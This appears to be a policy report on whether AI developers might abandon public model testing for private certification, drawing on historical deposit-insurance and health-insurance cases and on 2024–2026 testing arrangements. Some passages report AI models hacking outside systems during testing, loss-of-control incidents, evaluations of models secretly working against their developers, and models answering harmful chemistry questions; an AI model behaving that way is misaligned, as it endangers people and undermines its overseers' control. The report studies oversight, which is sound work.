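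Kansas also had a private deposit insurer, mainly for banks with a national charter, which could not join the state scheme. Davison and Ramirez (2021), in *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance*, found that about half of the state's national banks belonged to it at its peak. It hired accountants to examine applicants and charged more for deposits that exceeded a bank's capital. Its members were no more likely to fail later than other banks, but it stopped guaranteeing deposits in 1922, before the worst years, an option the state fund did not have. Researchers had for decades treated national banks as uninsured, so the private insurer also complicates their comparisons.

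### Texas banks

Texas offers a closer parallel to AI developers choosing between public testing and a private certificate that replaces it. From 1910, every state bank had to protect its depositors, either by joining a public fund with a flat fee or by buying a private guarantee. Gunther, Hooks and Robinson (1997), in *Adverse Selection and Competing Deposit Insurance Systems in Pre-Depression Texas*, compared 940 banks at the time they chose. Overall, safer banks were more likely to choose a private guarantee. The 63 banks that did so tended to be larger and, after adjusting for other differences, to have more capital. Older banks were also generally more likely to choose one. The banks with private guarantees held less cash, which doesn't fit the pattern.

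For ten years, this did no visible harm to the public fund. More than nine in ten banks belonged to it, few banks failed, and membership cost the average bank less than $50 a year. The law also banned switching. Large banks had insisted on the ban because they feared having to pay for losses after others had left.

The recession of 1920 pushed special charges on the fund's members up to 1.5% of deposits in 1921 and 1.8% in 1922, compared with a normal yearly fee of 0.25%. Bankers pressed to be allowed to leave, and in 1925 the legislature let them switch to the private option. It also weakened that option so much that a bank could satisfy the rules with bonds it already owned. About 300 of the more than 800 state banks switched within three months. The fund's share of eligible banks fell from 96% in January 1925 to 8.5% in December 1926, and the state abolished both options in February 1927.

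Nine in ten members left the public fund in 1925, mainly because it had become expensive just as the private alternative became almost free. Adverse selection can't explain much of this, since safe and risky members alike left. The private guarantee had been strict and unpopular in its original form. Developers could similarly leave public testing for a private AI certificate if legislators relaxed the certificate's requirements when public testing had become slow or expensive.

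Banks' freedom to choose doesn't fully explain these failures. All eight state schemes collapsed in the farm depression, including several that required every state bank to join a single fund. *Deposit Insurance, Bank Risk-Taking, and Failures* (2019), which covers all eight states, found no overall effect of deposit insurance on failure rates or risk-taking. The Texas fund met its obligations in full without taxpayers' help, though it took four years to wind up.

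Federal deposit insurance then survived a similar loss of stronger banks when it began. Spong and Regehr (2012) report that in June 1934, more than 58% of state banks in Kansas remained uninsured, compared with 14% in other states, and that the stronger banks tended to stay out. But membership was compulsory for national banks and for state banks in the Federal Reserve System, so the federal scheme had a large base of members that couldn't leave.

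### What the survivors had in common

| Programme | Who set the price | Tax money to fill the gap | Leaving and returning | Compulsory? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's generous plan | Insurer, based on members' costs | No; Harvard paid a fixed sum | Free to switch each year | No | Closed within three years |
| Traditional Medicare | Government | Yes | Free to switch at set times | Taxes are, the choice of plan isn't | Continues, at higher public cost |
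| German public insurance | Law, as a share of income | Some, but mostly contributions | Return restricted | For most people | Continues, with a worse pool |
| Kansas deposit fund | Law, almost flat, with a cap | No | Free to leave, but liable for past losses until 1926 | No | Stopped paying in 1925 |
| Texas deposit fund | Law, flat, plus special charges | No | No switching until 1925 | Yes, but with a private option | Abolished in 1927 |

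In all five programmes, the safer or cheaper members were more likely to leave or stay out, so selection alone doesn't determine whether a programme survives. The two survivors each had income that didn't depend on persuading members to stay: Medicare receives tax revenue, and Germany's programme has members who aren't allowed to leave. Texas made insurance compulsory but not membership of its public fund, and once its ban on switching ended, the insurance requirement did not help the fund survive.

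Fixing the price by law stops the kind of spiral that closed Harvard's plan, but it creates a deficit if costs rise. American taxpayers and premium payers cover Medicare's deficit. In Kansas, the cap on premiums protected the member banks, and their customers lost money instead.

The right to return seems to matter less. Harvard's staff could return to the generous plan every year, and people can return to traditional Medicare, yet the Harvard plan closed and traditional Medicare survived. Easy return probably encourages people to leave, since they risk less by trying the alternative. It also means the public programme must keep enough capacity for people it isn't serving.

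Five cases are too few to establish a rule. Researchers also tend to study programmes in which something dramatic happened, so Alcoa's health insurance, where adverse selection did little harm, is probably more typical than Harvard's.

### Where AI testing resembles these programmes

The tax-funded testers in Britain and the United States look most like Medicare, because they have no fee to raise when developers leave. But Medicare's members have a legal right to the care it pays for, and tens of millions of voters depend on it. A public tester lacks that political protection, because legislators must approve its budget and only a few companies use it.

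American testing looks more like Kansas in its rules for leaving, since membership is voluntary, but those rules are weaker. Until 1926, a Kansas bank that left still had to help pay for earlier failures, whereas an AI developer that stops submitting models to CAISI has pledged no bonds and owes nothing.

An insurance pool works best when its members' losses are unrelated, because members who avoid losses can then cover those who don't. In the farm depression, falling crop prices hurt every bank in Kansas at once. Testing costs can also rise for all developers together, because each new generation of models tends to need a larger computing budget to test. Adding developers to the pool would do little to smooth out that kind of increase.

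### Where the comparison fails

A public tester can't go bankrupt the way the deposit funds did, however risky its pool becomes, because it only produces information about its members and doesn't pay for their losses as an insurer does. If a model that AISI had tested caused a disaster, AISI might lose its reputation, but it wouldn't have to pay for the damage.

This difference also affects who wants to join. A sick person values generous insurance because it will probably pay out, and a weak bank values a guarantee that reassures its customers. A developer of a dangerous model gets no payout from a test and may get an unfavourable verdict. Evidence that sick patients and weak banks stay in shared programmes therefore doesn't show that developers of dangerous models would stay in public testing. The evidence is more relevant to developers whose models are expensive to test, if the public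 tester charges everyone the same fee.

When a healthy person leaves an insurance pool, a subsidy can replace the lost premium, but money alone can't replace the comparison a public tester loses when a safe developer leaves. Medicare has a mild form of this problem because the government calculates risk scores from the medical bills of people in traditional Medicare. About 28 million people are still enrolled there, so the government has plenty of bills to use, whereas a public tester left with two developers would have very little to compare.

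Small numbers also make fees unstable. Suppose, with invented figures, that tests cost $5m on average with a standard deviation of $3m, and that the costs are unrelated to one another. The average cost would typically differ from $5m by about $30,000 (0.6%) in a pool of 10,000 tests, but by about $1.3m (27%) in a pool of five. A fee based on last year's average could therefore jump by a quarter even if no developer left.

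It would also be hard to recognise adverse selection if it happened. Harvard's generous plan covered about 1,300 full-time employees in 1994, enough to show a clear difference between those who left and those who stayed. If two of five AI developers left public testing at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the two whose models were cheapest to test, because five developers form ten possible pairs. Statisticians usually want a probability of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance. A government that waited for statistical proof of adverse selection might lose most frontier developers from its programme first.

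There are so few developers that officials can ask one why it left instead of inferring the reason from statistics. They can also negotiate terms with each company or write a rule with all five in mind, which no health insurer could do for thousands of patients. But the developers can bargain too. A public tester that might lose the country's most advanced model would have a strong reason to offer its developer an easier test, whereas Medicare doesn't change its terms because one patient threatens to leave.

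## Where AI developers take their models now

As of December 2026, no leading American AI developer is known to have replaced government testing with private certification. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the most private assessors, also have the oldest agreements with the American public tester. The clearest loss for a public tester came in Britain, where AISI did not receive the latest version of Anthropic's Mythos model in September 2026.

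### The American tester

The US Commerce Department's AI tester began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with it in August 2024, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. That November, the American and British testers published their first joint evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

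CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk reports that it had already renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI's announcement did not name Meta, although Tom's Hardware described the five companies with agreements as every major American developer.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10m a year, while Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, gives $15m and cites another think tank, IFP. Neither explains the difference, which may come from counting different years or different sources of money. Either budget is small. Associated Press puts the centre's at about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, which implies roughly $80m for AISI. Sexton wants Congress to give the American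 centre at least $100m.

The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests the company was not trying to avoid public testing.

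The White House has also refused to hand over key documents about its framework for voluntary hacking tests, which it finished in August. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for the documents.

Developers have less reason to take a public test when only the government learns the results, because passing can't then improve their reputation with customers or insurers.

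Passing a test may not protect a developer from the government either. In June 2026, an export order effectively suspended Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes that the order came after another company found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Such an episode gives developers good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government, so they may keep submitting models even if the test itself does little for them.

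Developers that publish their models for anyone to download cannot avoid public testing by refusing to cooperate. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their models this way, and the centre released an evaluation of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. Testers can run their own copy of such a model for as long as they can afford to. But they get the model only after its release, and the leading American developers keep their best models closed.

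### What testing costs now

Hugging Face estimates that one round of repeated tests on nine models costs about $320,000. At that price, a $10m annual budget would pay for about 31 rounds, with nothing left for staff or secure computers.

Harder tests can require unpublished software flaws as well as computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a tougher hacking benchmark built on serious flaws of this kind. EquiStamp would have to buy them on a market where one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1m to $2m, or 10-20% of the centre's budget by the lower estimate. The tester would also have to replace any flaw that became public.

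Testers also get little time with new models. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks, through a single connection that has usage limits and is shared with other testers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and received four. It had already narrowed its assessment. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that, under a voluntary standard for such work, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

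These pressures affect public and private testers alike, so they don't clearly push developers from one to the other. The centre also charges no fee, so it can't pass higher costs on to developers. It would run fewer or shallower tests instead, and a developer might even prefer a shallower test.

### Britain loses access to a model

AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. It also has voluntary relationships with the main developers. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI says it was one of the first companies to sign agreements with both governments' testers.

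In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model.

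Anthropic had already declined to give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the company said only a set of American organisations could use the model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Either Astra had already been through American review, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

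The reports also concerned Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. Neither company confirmed the account to Kelly.

The White House asked to review models first and did not ask the companies to exclude Britain permanently. But a delay can do nearly as much damage as a refusal if the developer releases its model soon after the American review. AISI would then have only the version that ordinary customers use, and no influence over the release.

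Neither the first view nor the second explains this episode well. The first predicts that easy cases leave early, but a newer Mythos model was probably among the harder ones to test. The second predicts that risky developers will look for a lenient private certifier, but these models were supposed to go to another government first. AISI's rival was a public tester with an eighth of AISI's budget and much more power over the developers.

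### Testing with Scale AI

In February 2025, the American centre created an optional route that could have led to adverse selection. It authorised Scale AI, a company that mainly supplies training data to AI developers, to test models on its behalf, using tests the two would design together. A developer of any size could then have Scale AI test its models and choose whether to share the results with government testers around the world. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build expensive testing facilities, which would still be unlikely to meet demand.

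This would let a developer hide a failure, just as it could by shopping among certifiers. Suppose the six safe developers and four risky ones from the earlier example all test with Scale. On average, about seven pass and three fail. If those that fail say nothing, officials see seven passes and no failures, although about one in six of the developers that passed is risky. Officials could infer that the other three had failed if they knew that ten developers had taken the test, but the announcement included no promise to give them that number.

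The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, came out roughly 20 months later. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could serve good or harmful purposes, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

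This use of Scale helps the public tester more than the original offer did. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. Giving 30 models the same test provides officials with a comparison group, which they lose if each developer decides what to share. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. FedScoop does not report how many developers, if any, tested with Scale and kept the results to themselves.

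### Assessors inside Anthropic

Private assessors have gained much deeper access in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot, begun in February, that examined the risk that AI agents would work against the developers using them internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. This access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents the arrangement as a way to make the company publicly accountable for decisions that depend on information it can't publish.

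Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the second level see more and can publish without permission. Anthropic may redact some information, but the evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions. METR is at the third level, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products to other companies.

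Redactions can leave outsiders unable to check a conclusion, as Anthropic's did in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the details were commercially valuable and could help other developers speed up. METR's assessment began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it doesn't test the new terms.

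METR doesn't take payment from AI companies, apart from free use of their products, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. A developer could therefore put pressure on METR by withholding its next model.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. The newsletter writer thezvi sets out the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

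| Assessor | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two published reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | One training run at first; a second, broader assessment not yet agreed |
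| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no publication of results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

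Critics compare these terms with a promise that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, said Altman had overpromised and the company wanted to withdraw the promise quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom the company has not approved in advance.

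A developer that sets the scope of an assessment can get a favorable result even from strict assessors by excluding its weakest points. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose the assessment topics for this reason, and several of them are serious risks. But according to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

### The White House accord

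In a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September 2026, six companies promised to monitor their models and undergo independent assessment. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, CNA reports. Each company will also aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by the end of January 2027.

The accord doesn't define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism doesn't depend on who makes it. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has already described its four embedded assessors as supporting its commitments under the accord.

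The accord could make public testing look redundant without replacing it. In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators.

### The record so far

The table lists the announced arrangements and known problems. Companies don't have to publicise a test, a refusal or a delay, so a dash means only that the announcements and press reports mention nothing.

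| Developer | Public testers | Private assessors | Known refusals, delays or limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US agreement since August 2024; UK agreement, with Astra tested before release in 2026 | METR pilot, early 2026; SecureBio on Astra, 2026; four embedded assessors, November 2026 | SecureBio lost one of five agreed days with Astra; White House asked OpenAI to hold back new models from the UK, September 2026 |
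| Anthropic | US agreement since August 2024; joint US–UK evaluation, November 2024 | METR pilot, early 2026; Accenture, September 2026; METR embedded and SecureBio, October 2026 | Mythos 5.1 not given to the UK, September 2026; same White House request; heavy redactions in METR's report, November 2026 |
| Google | US agreement, May 2026 | METR pilot, early 2026 | – |
| Microsoft | US agreement, May 2026 | – | – |
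| xAI (part of SpaceX) | US agreement, May 2026 | – | – |
| Meta | Not named in May 2026 | METR pilot, early 2026 | – |

Every company in the table except Microsoft has also agreed to hire an auditor under the accord.

### Adding to public tests, for now

So far, private assessment appears to supplement public testing. Four of the six developers have both an American testing agreement and a commitment to hire an outside auditor. The two developers with the most private assessors joined public testing almost two years before the next three. If private assessment were replacing public testing, those two should have been the first to leave.

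Public and private assessors also examine different things. CAISI's agreements focus on abilities that matter for national security, while the embedded assessors mostly study how models behave during training and inside the company. This resembles the division of work Stein and colleagues recommended, but it came from separate deals. Private assessors now handle some of the hardest questions, such as whether a model is hiding its intentions.

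Private testing could become more important even if no developer leaves public testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that a model with bad intentions could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. If so, a government test just before release would come too late for some of the worst risks, and the embedded assessors would be the only outsiders able to notice them.

No private assessment in this record is a certificate that replaces public testing. Federal testing is voluntary, so there is no legal duty for a certificate to remove, and the embedded assessors publish findings rather than issue a pass that others must accept. The first view has therefore had little chance to come true, though that could change if the *FRONTIER Act* became law.

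A developer could also keep its agreement with a public tester while submitting fewer models, submitting them later or allowing less access. CAISI's May 2026 announcement included a total for its evaluations but no breakdown by developer. It also left out the staff time and computing each evaluation took, which would help show whether easy cases had left public testing.

### Are the absentees riskier?

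Meta comes closest to the pattern the second view predicts. CAISI's announcement did not name Meta, but the company has joined a private assessment and agreed to hire an auditor. One of its models also hacked an outside system during testing. But Taylor (2026) points out in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic did this too. Both of those companies have had public testing agreements since 2024.

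Three of the six developers in the table were therefore involved in such incidents. One of them, Meta, was the only developer in the table not named in the agreements. Even if incidents were unrelated to signing, the one developer not named would have a one in two chance of being among those three. Meta may also have signed since May or be discussing terms.

Known incidents are a poor measure of risk, because a company that tests more models and lets more outsiders examine them will find and disclose more problems. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, says the company's attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Outside investigators studied that attack closely, but a developer that nobody has investigated could have a similar record without anyone knowing. A fair comparison would need the same tests on every developer's models, with the same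 access and time.

### Politics, secrecy or money

Politics explains the best-documented loss of access better than adverse selection does. AISI had the money and skilled staff, and it had tested at least one of OpenAI's strongest models before release. A White House request then threatened its access to the next ones. Anthropic's separate explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1 was also about who was allowed to use the model, and Anthropic did not mention the cost of testing or a preference for a private certifier. Companies can give reasons that suit them, but the American official's account fits Anthropic's.

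Budgets explain less about where developers take their models than about how much testing each body can do. The American centre is in the favoured position despite its small budget, while AISI has a large budget but uncertain access to models. More money would let the American centre run longer tests and pay enough to keep its staff, but it would not give AISI the right to see a model early. The EU's powers to evaluate models without a developer's agreement address the access problem more directly.

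Secrecy may be hiding selection as well as discouraging public testing. The American centre has published no recent reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer has started to send only its weaker models. The White House may know, but it has chosen not to publish even the framework. The public record supports only the conclusion that no developer has visibly withdrawn from public testing.

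Even complete records might not settle the question, because six developers is a small sample, only one more than in the earlier example. If one developer were absent and it was the riskiest, chance alone would produce that result one time in six. If the riskiest three were absent, the probability would be one in 20, which only just meets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Records of individual models would be more useful than agreements signed in 2024 or 2026, which cannot show whether a developer submits models only when it expects a good result. A developer may release several models a year, and officials could check for this pattern by comparing those it submits with those it doesn't. The models would not be fully independent evidence, because the same managers decide whether to submit each one.

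## Rules that could keep public testing viable

A government can change how it pays for its tests, which developers have to take them, and who checks private certifiers. No single rule deals with every way public testing can fail, and some rules create new problems.

### A levy on every developer

In the example of the ten developers, whose tests cost $1m to $10m, a developer that left the public tester stopped paying its fee. A levy removes that saving. If the government charged all ten developers $5.5m a year and then tested their models for free, it would collect the full $55m that the tests cost. A developer that went private would owe the levy as well as the private bill, so no developer would leave to save money.

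Some developers might still leave for a faster test. If the same seven left, testing the other three would cost $27m, which a levy of $2.7m on each of the ten would cover. The industry would still spend $62m in total, as it did under fees, but the developers that left would now share the cost of the hard cases. The developer with the $10m test would pay $2.7m instead of $9m, and the one with the $7m test would pay $10.7m instead of $8m.

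A levy also protects a public tester with high fixed costs. If this tester's fixed costs were $20m a year, the levy would rise to $4.7m. If it charged fees instead, the three remaining developers would have to pay an average of about $15.7m each, so they would also switch to private certification.

A flat levy is hard on small companies. A charge of $5.5m is 11% of revenue for a developer that earns $50m a year, but about 0.1% for one that earns $5bn. The government could base the levy on revenue or computing instead. Trout (2024) proposed a similar levy to fund a government disaster insurance programme. Developers above a computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on how much computing they used.

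Most American proposals would fund public testing through taxes. The draft Great American AI Act, which preceded the *FRONTIER Act*, would have authorised the $100m a year that Sexton wants for CAISI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) expects expert staff and classified computer systems to be the main constraints at that level of funding, since running tests takes far less computing than training a model. Khan is probably right, because $100m would pay for more than 300 rounds of repeated tests at Hugging Face's prices.

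Tax funding also removes price as a reason for developers to leave public testing. A levy that goes directly to the tester is less vulnerable to annual budget votes, but the companies that pay it would have a reason to lobby against it.

### Charging for the work

Developers would also stop leaving the public tester if it charged each of them the cost of its own test. But if testing is voluntary and no developer will pay more than $7m, the models that cost $8m, $9m and $10m to test will go untested.

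A small levy would fix this. If the tester capped its fee at $7m, the three most expensive tests would leave it $6m short, which a levy of $0.6m on each developer would cover. Developers would owe the levy whether or not they took the test, so it wouldn't put them off testing. This levy would be much smaller than one that paid for every test. But a tester that can pass on all its costs has less reason to control them, and developers wouldn't know their bills in advance.

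Transfers between testers avoid the problem in another way, by charging every developer the same price but paying each tester according to the cost of its work. Suppose every developer pays $5.5m to the tester it chooses. Private certifiers take the seven developers that are cheapest to test, collect $38.5m for work that costs $28m, and pay the $10.5m difference into a common fund. The public tester collects $16.5m from the other three developers, whose tests cost $27m, and the fund covers the $10.5m shortfall.

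Private certifiers would still add their $1m margin, so a private test would cost $6.5m and a public one $5.5m. No developer could save money by leaving public testing. Both prices are below $7m, so even the model that costs $10m to test would get tested.

Every recognised certifier would have to belong to the fund. Otherwise, a certifier outside it could offer a price of $2m to the developer whose test costs $1m. The fund would also have to predict what each test should cost, because certifiers would have no reason to economise if it paid whatever they spent.

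Certifiers could still seek out models that cost less to test than the fund predicts, as Medicare's private plans did with patients. Suppose the fund can only sort tests into two groups by cost. It allows $3m for each of the five cheapest tests and $8m for each of the five most expensive, which is the average cost in each group. Private certifiers can then profitably run the $1m and $6m tests for less than the public tester charges. If those two developers leave, the public tester receives $44m for eight tests that cost $48m.

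No more developers leave if the government covers the $4m gap. If the tester raises its fee instead, two more leave before the fee settles at $6.5m. Six then remain in the pool, compared with three under a flat fee without transfers, so crude predictions are much better than none.

### A test that nobody can skip

A compulsory public test would retain developers that want to leave because they fear a bad result, whereas changing who pays for testing would not. Every developer above some threshold would have to take the public test, and a private certificate could supplement it but not replace it.

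In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan, who analysed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, notes that Anthropic's proposal of the same month is stricter. Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Sexton also wants models that fail to stay off the market, but wants those decisions to expire after a set time and officials to be able to reverse them.

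A compulsory public test prevents adverse selection even if developers may ignore the result, because it keeps every developer in the pool and preserves the tester's comparison group. The power to block a release matters for safety, but the tester doesn't need it to prevent adverse selection. A government that doesn't want to license AI models could therefore still require developers to submit them for testing.

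Khan argues that a compulsory test could achieve little if the tester lacks capacity. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline, so the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to test.

Suppose the public tester in the ten-developer example can pay for only $27.5m of tests before the deadline. If it starts with the cheapest, it finishes six for $21m and can't afford the seventh, so the four models that are hardest to test go on sale without a finished test. If it starts with the most expensive, it finishes three and leaves seven easier ones. If legislators judge the tester by how many deadlines it meets, it has a strong reason to start with the cheapest.

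Khan suggests giving the tester a limited extension when it misses a deadline. This would help if several models arrived at once, but a tester with half the capacity it needs would fall further behind every year. It needs either more money or a smaller compulsory test. A basic test capped at $2m per model would cost $19m for all ten models. The remaining $8.5m would be enough to complete the full test of even the hardest model.

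OpenAI's plan would override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI was ready, neither the states nor the federal government would have working rules.

### The EU can test without permission

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to test a model without the developer's agreement, though the EU doesn't require a public test of every model. Article 92 of the AI Act allows such tests to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, if documents haven't settled the question, or to investigate Europe-wide risks from the most powerful models.

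Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the same access as the developer's own employees. They can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did, which could stop it from learning the tests and training its next model to pass them.

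The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Fines can reach €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can keep a model off the market in an emergency if it finds initial evidence that the developer broke the law.

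These powers would help with access problems like the one AISI had in Britain, but they do less to keep a broad mix of models in public testing. Officials need a reason for each test, so they may see mostly models that already worry them and few ordinary ones for comparison. The EU would need to routinely test every advanced model to get that comparison.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This discourages experts from being lenient with past or future clients. But many people who know how to test advanced models have worked with the companies that build them, so applying the rule strictly could leave the Commission with few experts.

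### Retesting certified models

If private certificates replace public tests, the public tester can still retest a random sample of certified models. Retesting would expose lenient certifiers, as repeat measurements did in Gujarat, and let the public tester see some easy cases. The *FRONTIER Act* would allow a version of such retesting.

With few developers, the public tester would do better to retest a fixed number each year than to give each one a separate chance of a retest. Suppose the seven cheapest cases have gone private and each has a one in five chance of a retest each year. The public tester would retest none of them in about one year in five. Drawing two of the seven at random each year would prevent this. At an average of $4m each, the retests would cost $8m a year, or $0.8m for each of the ten developers if a levy paid for them.

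The penalty also has to be large enough to deter cheating. Suppose a certifier can save $2m by skipping half of a $4m test. If the public tester retests two models in seven and finds the omission half the time, the certifier has a one-in-seven chance of being caught. Cheating is then profitable on average unless the penalty is more than $14m. A small certifier might not be able to pay that much, so the threat of losing its licence would have to be the main deterrent.

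### Charging for abandoned cases

A provider of last resort also needs money for the cases that private certifiers abandon. Suppose a certifier charges $6m in advance for a test that turns out to cost $10m. After spending $5m, it can finish and lose $4m, or give up and keep $1m. If giving up meant paying the public tester $8m to repeat and complete the work, the certifier would lose $7m by giving up, so it would finish.

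A bankrupt certifier can't pay the charge for stopping partway, so the government would have to collect a deposit in advance or require insurance. The charge would also make certifiers more careful about which models they accept. More hard cases would then go to the public tester, but they would arrive at the start instead of months later with half the work to repeat. A certifier that stops because the developer won't fix a danger should be exempt, since the charge would otherwise give it a reason to keep quiet about the danger.

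### Letting someone else choose the certifier

Developers can look for a lenient certifier only if they are allowed to choose their own. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. An opt-in industry fee would fund the audits. The federation, a policy nonprofit, expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent, and wants government oversight of private auditors to be able to withstand that change.

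The proposal resembles the plan for English building control, in which a public body would assign inspectors to builders. The main difference is that developers could choose whether to use the clearinghouse. In the earlier ratings example, a safe developer gained slightly from a strict test and a risky one lost. An opt-in clearinghouse would therefore tend to attract safe developers, while risky ones kept choosing their own auditors. To prevent this, the government would have to make the clearinghouse compulsory or recognise only audits that the clearinghouse had assigned.

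Random assignment can also ruin a small auditor. Suppose five auditors each receive two of the ten models and charge $6.5m per test, which is the average cost plus their margin. There is a one in nine chance that the same auditor gets the two tests that cost $9m and $10m, and loses $6m. If auditors could refuse tests, they would refuse these two, and the public tester would have to take them. The clearinghouse could avoid both problems by paying auditors more for harder tests.

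Other proposals change who pays auditors or whom they may work for. Under a plan published in Tech Policy Press, an independent nonprofit would manage a shared industry fund for assessors, with rules on who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using research centres that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. The federation accepts that adding them to the government's tests of hacking ability would take more time and money.

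Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls OpenAI's proposal the weakest of three proposals on independence, because developers would hire their own auditors. Developers would do so for the yearly audit, but OpenAI also wants regular technical assessments by organisations that CAISI has certified. Khan would add independent selection and rotation of auditors.

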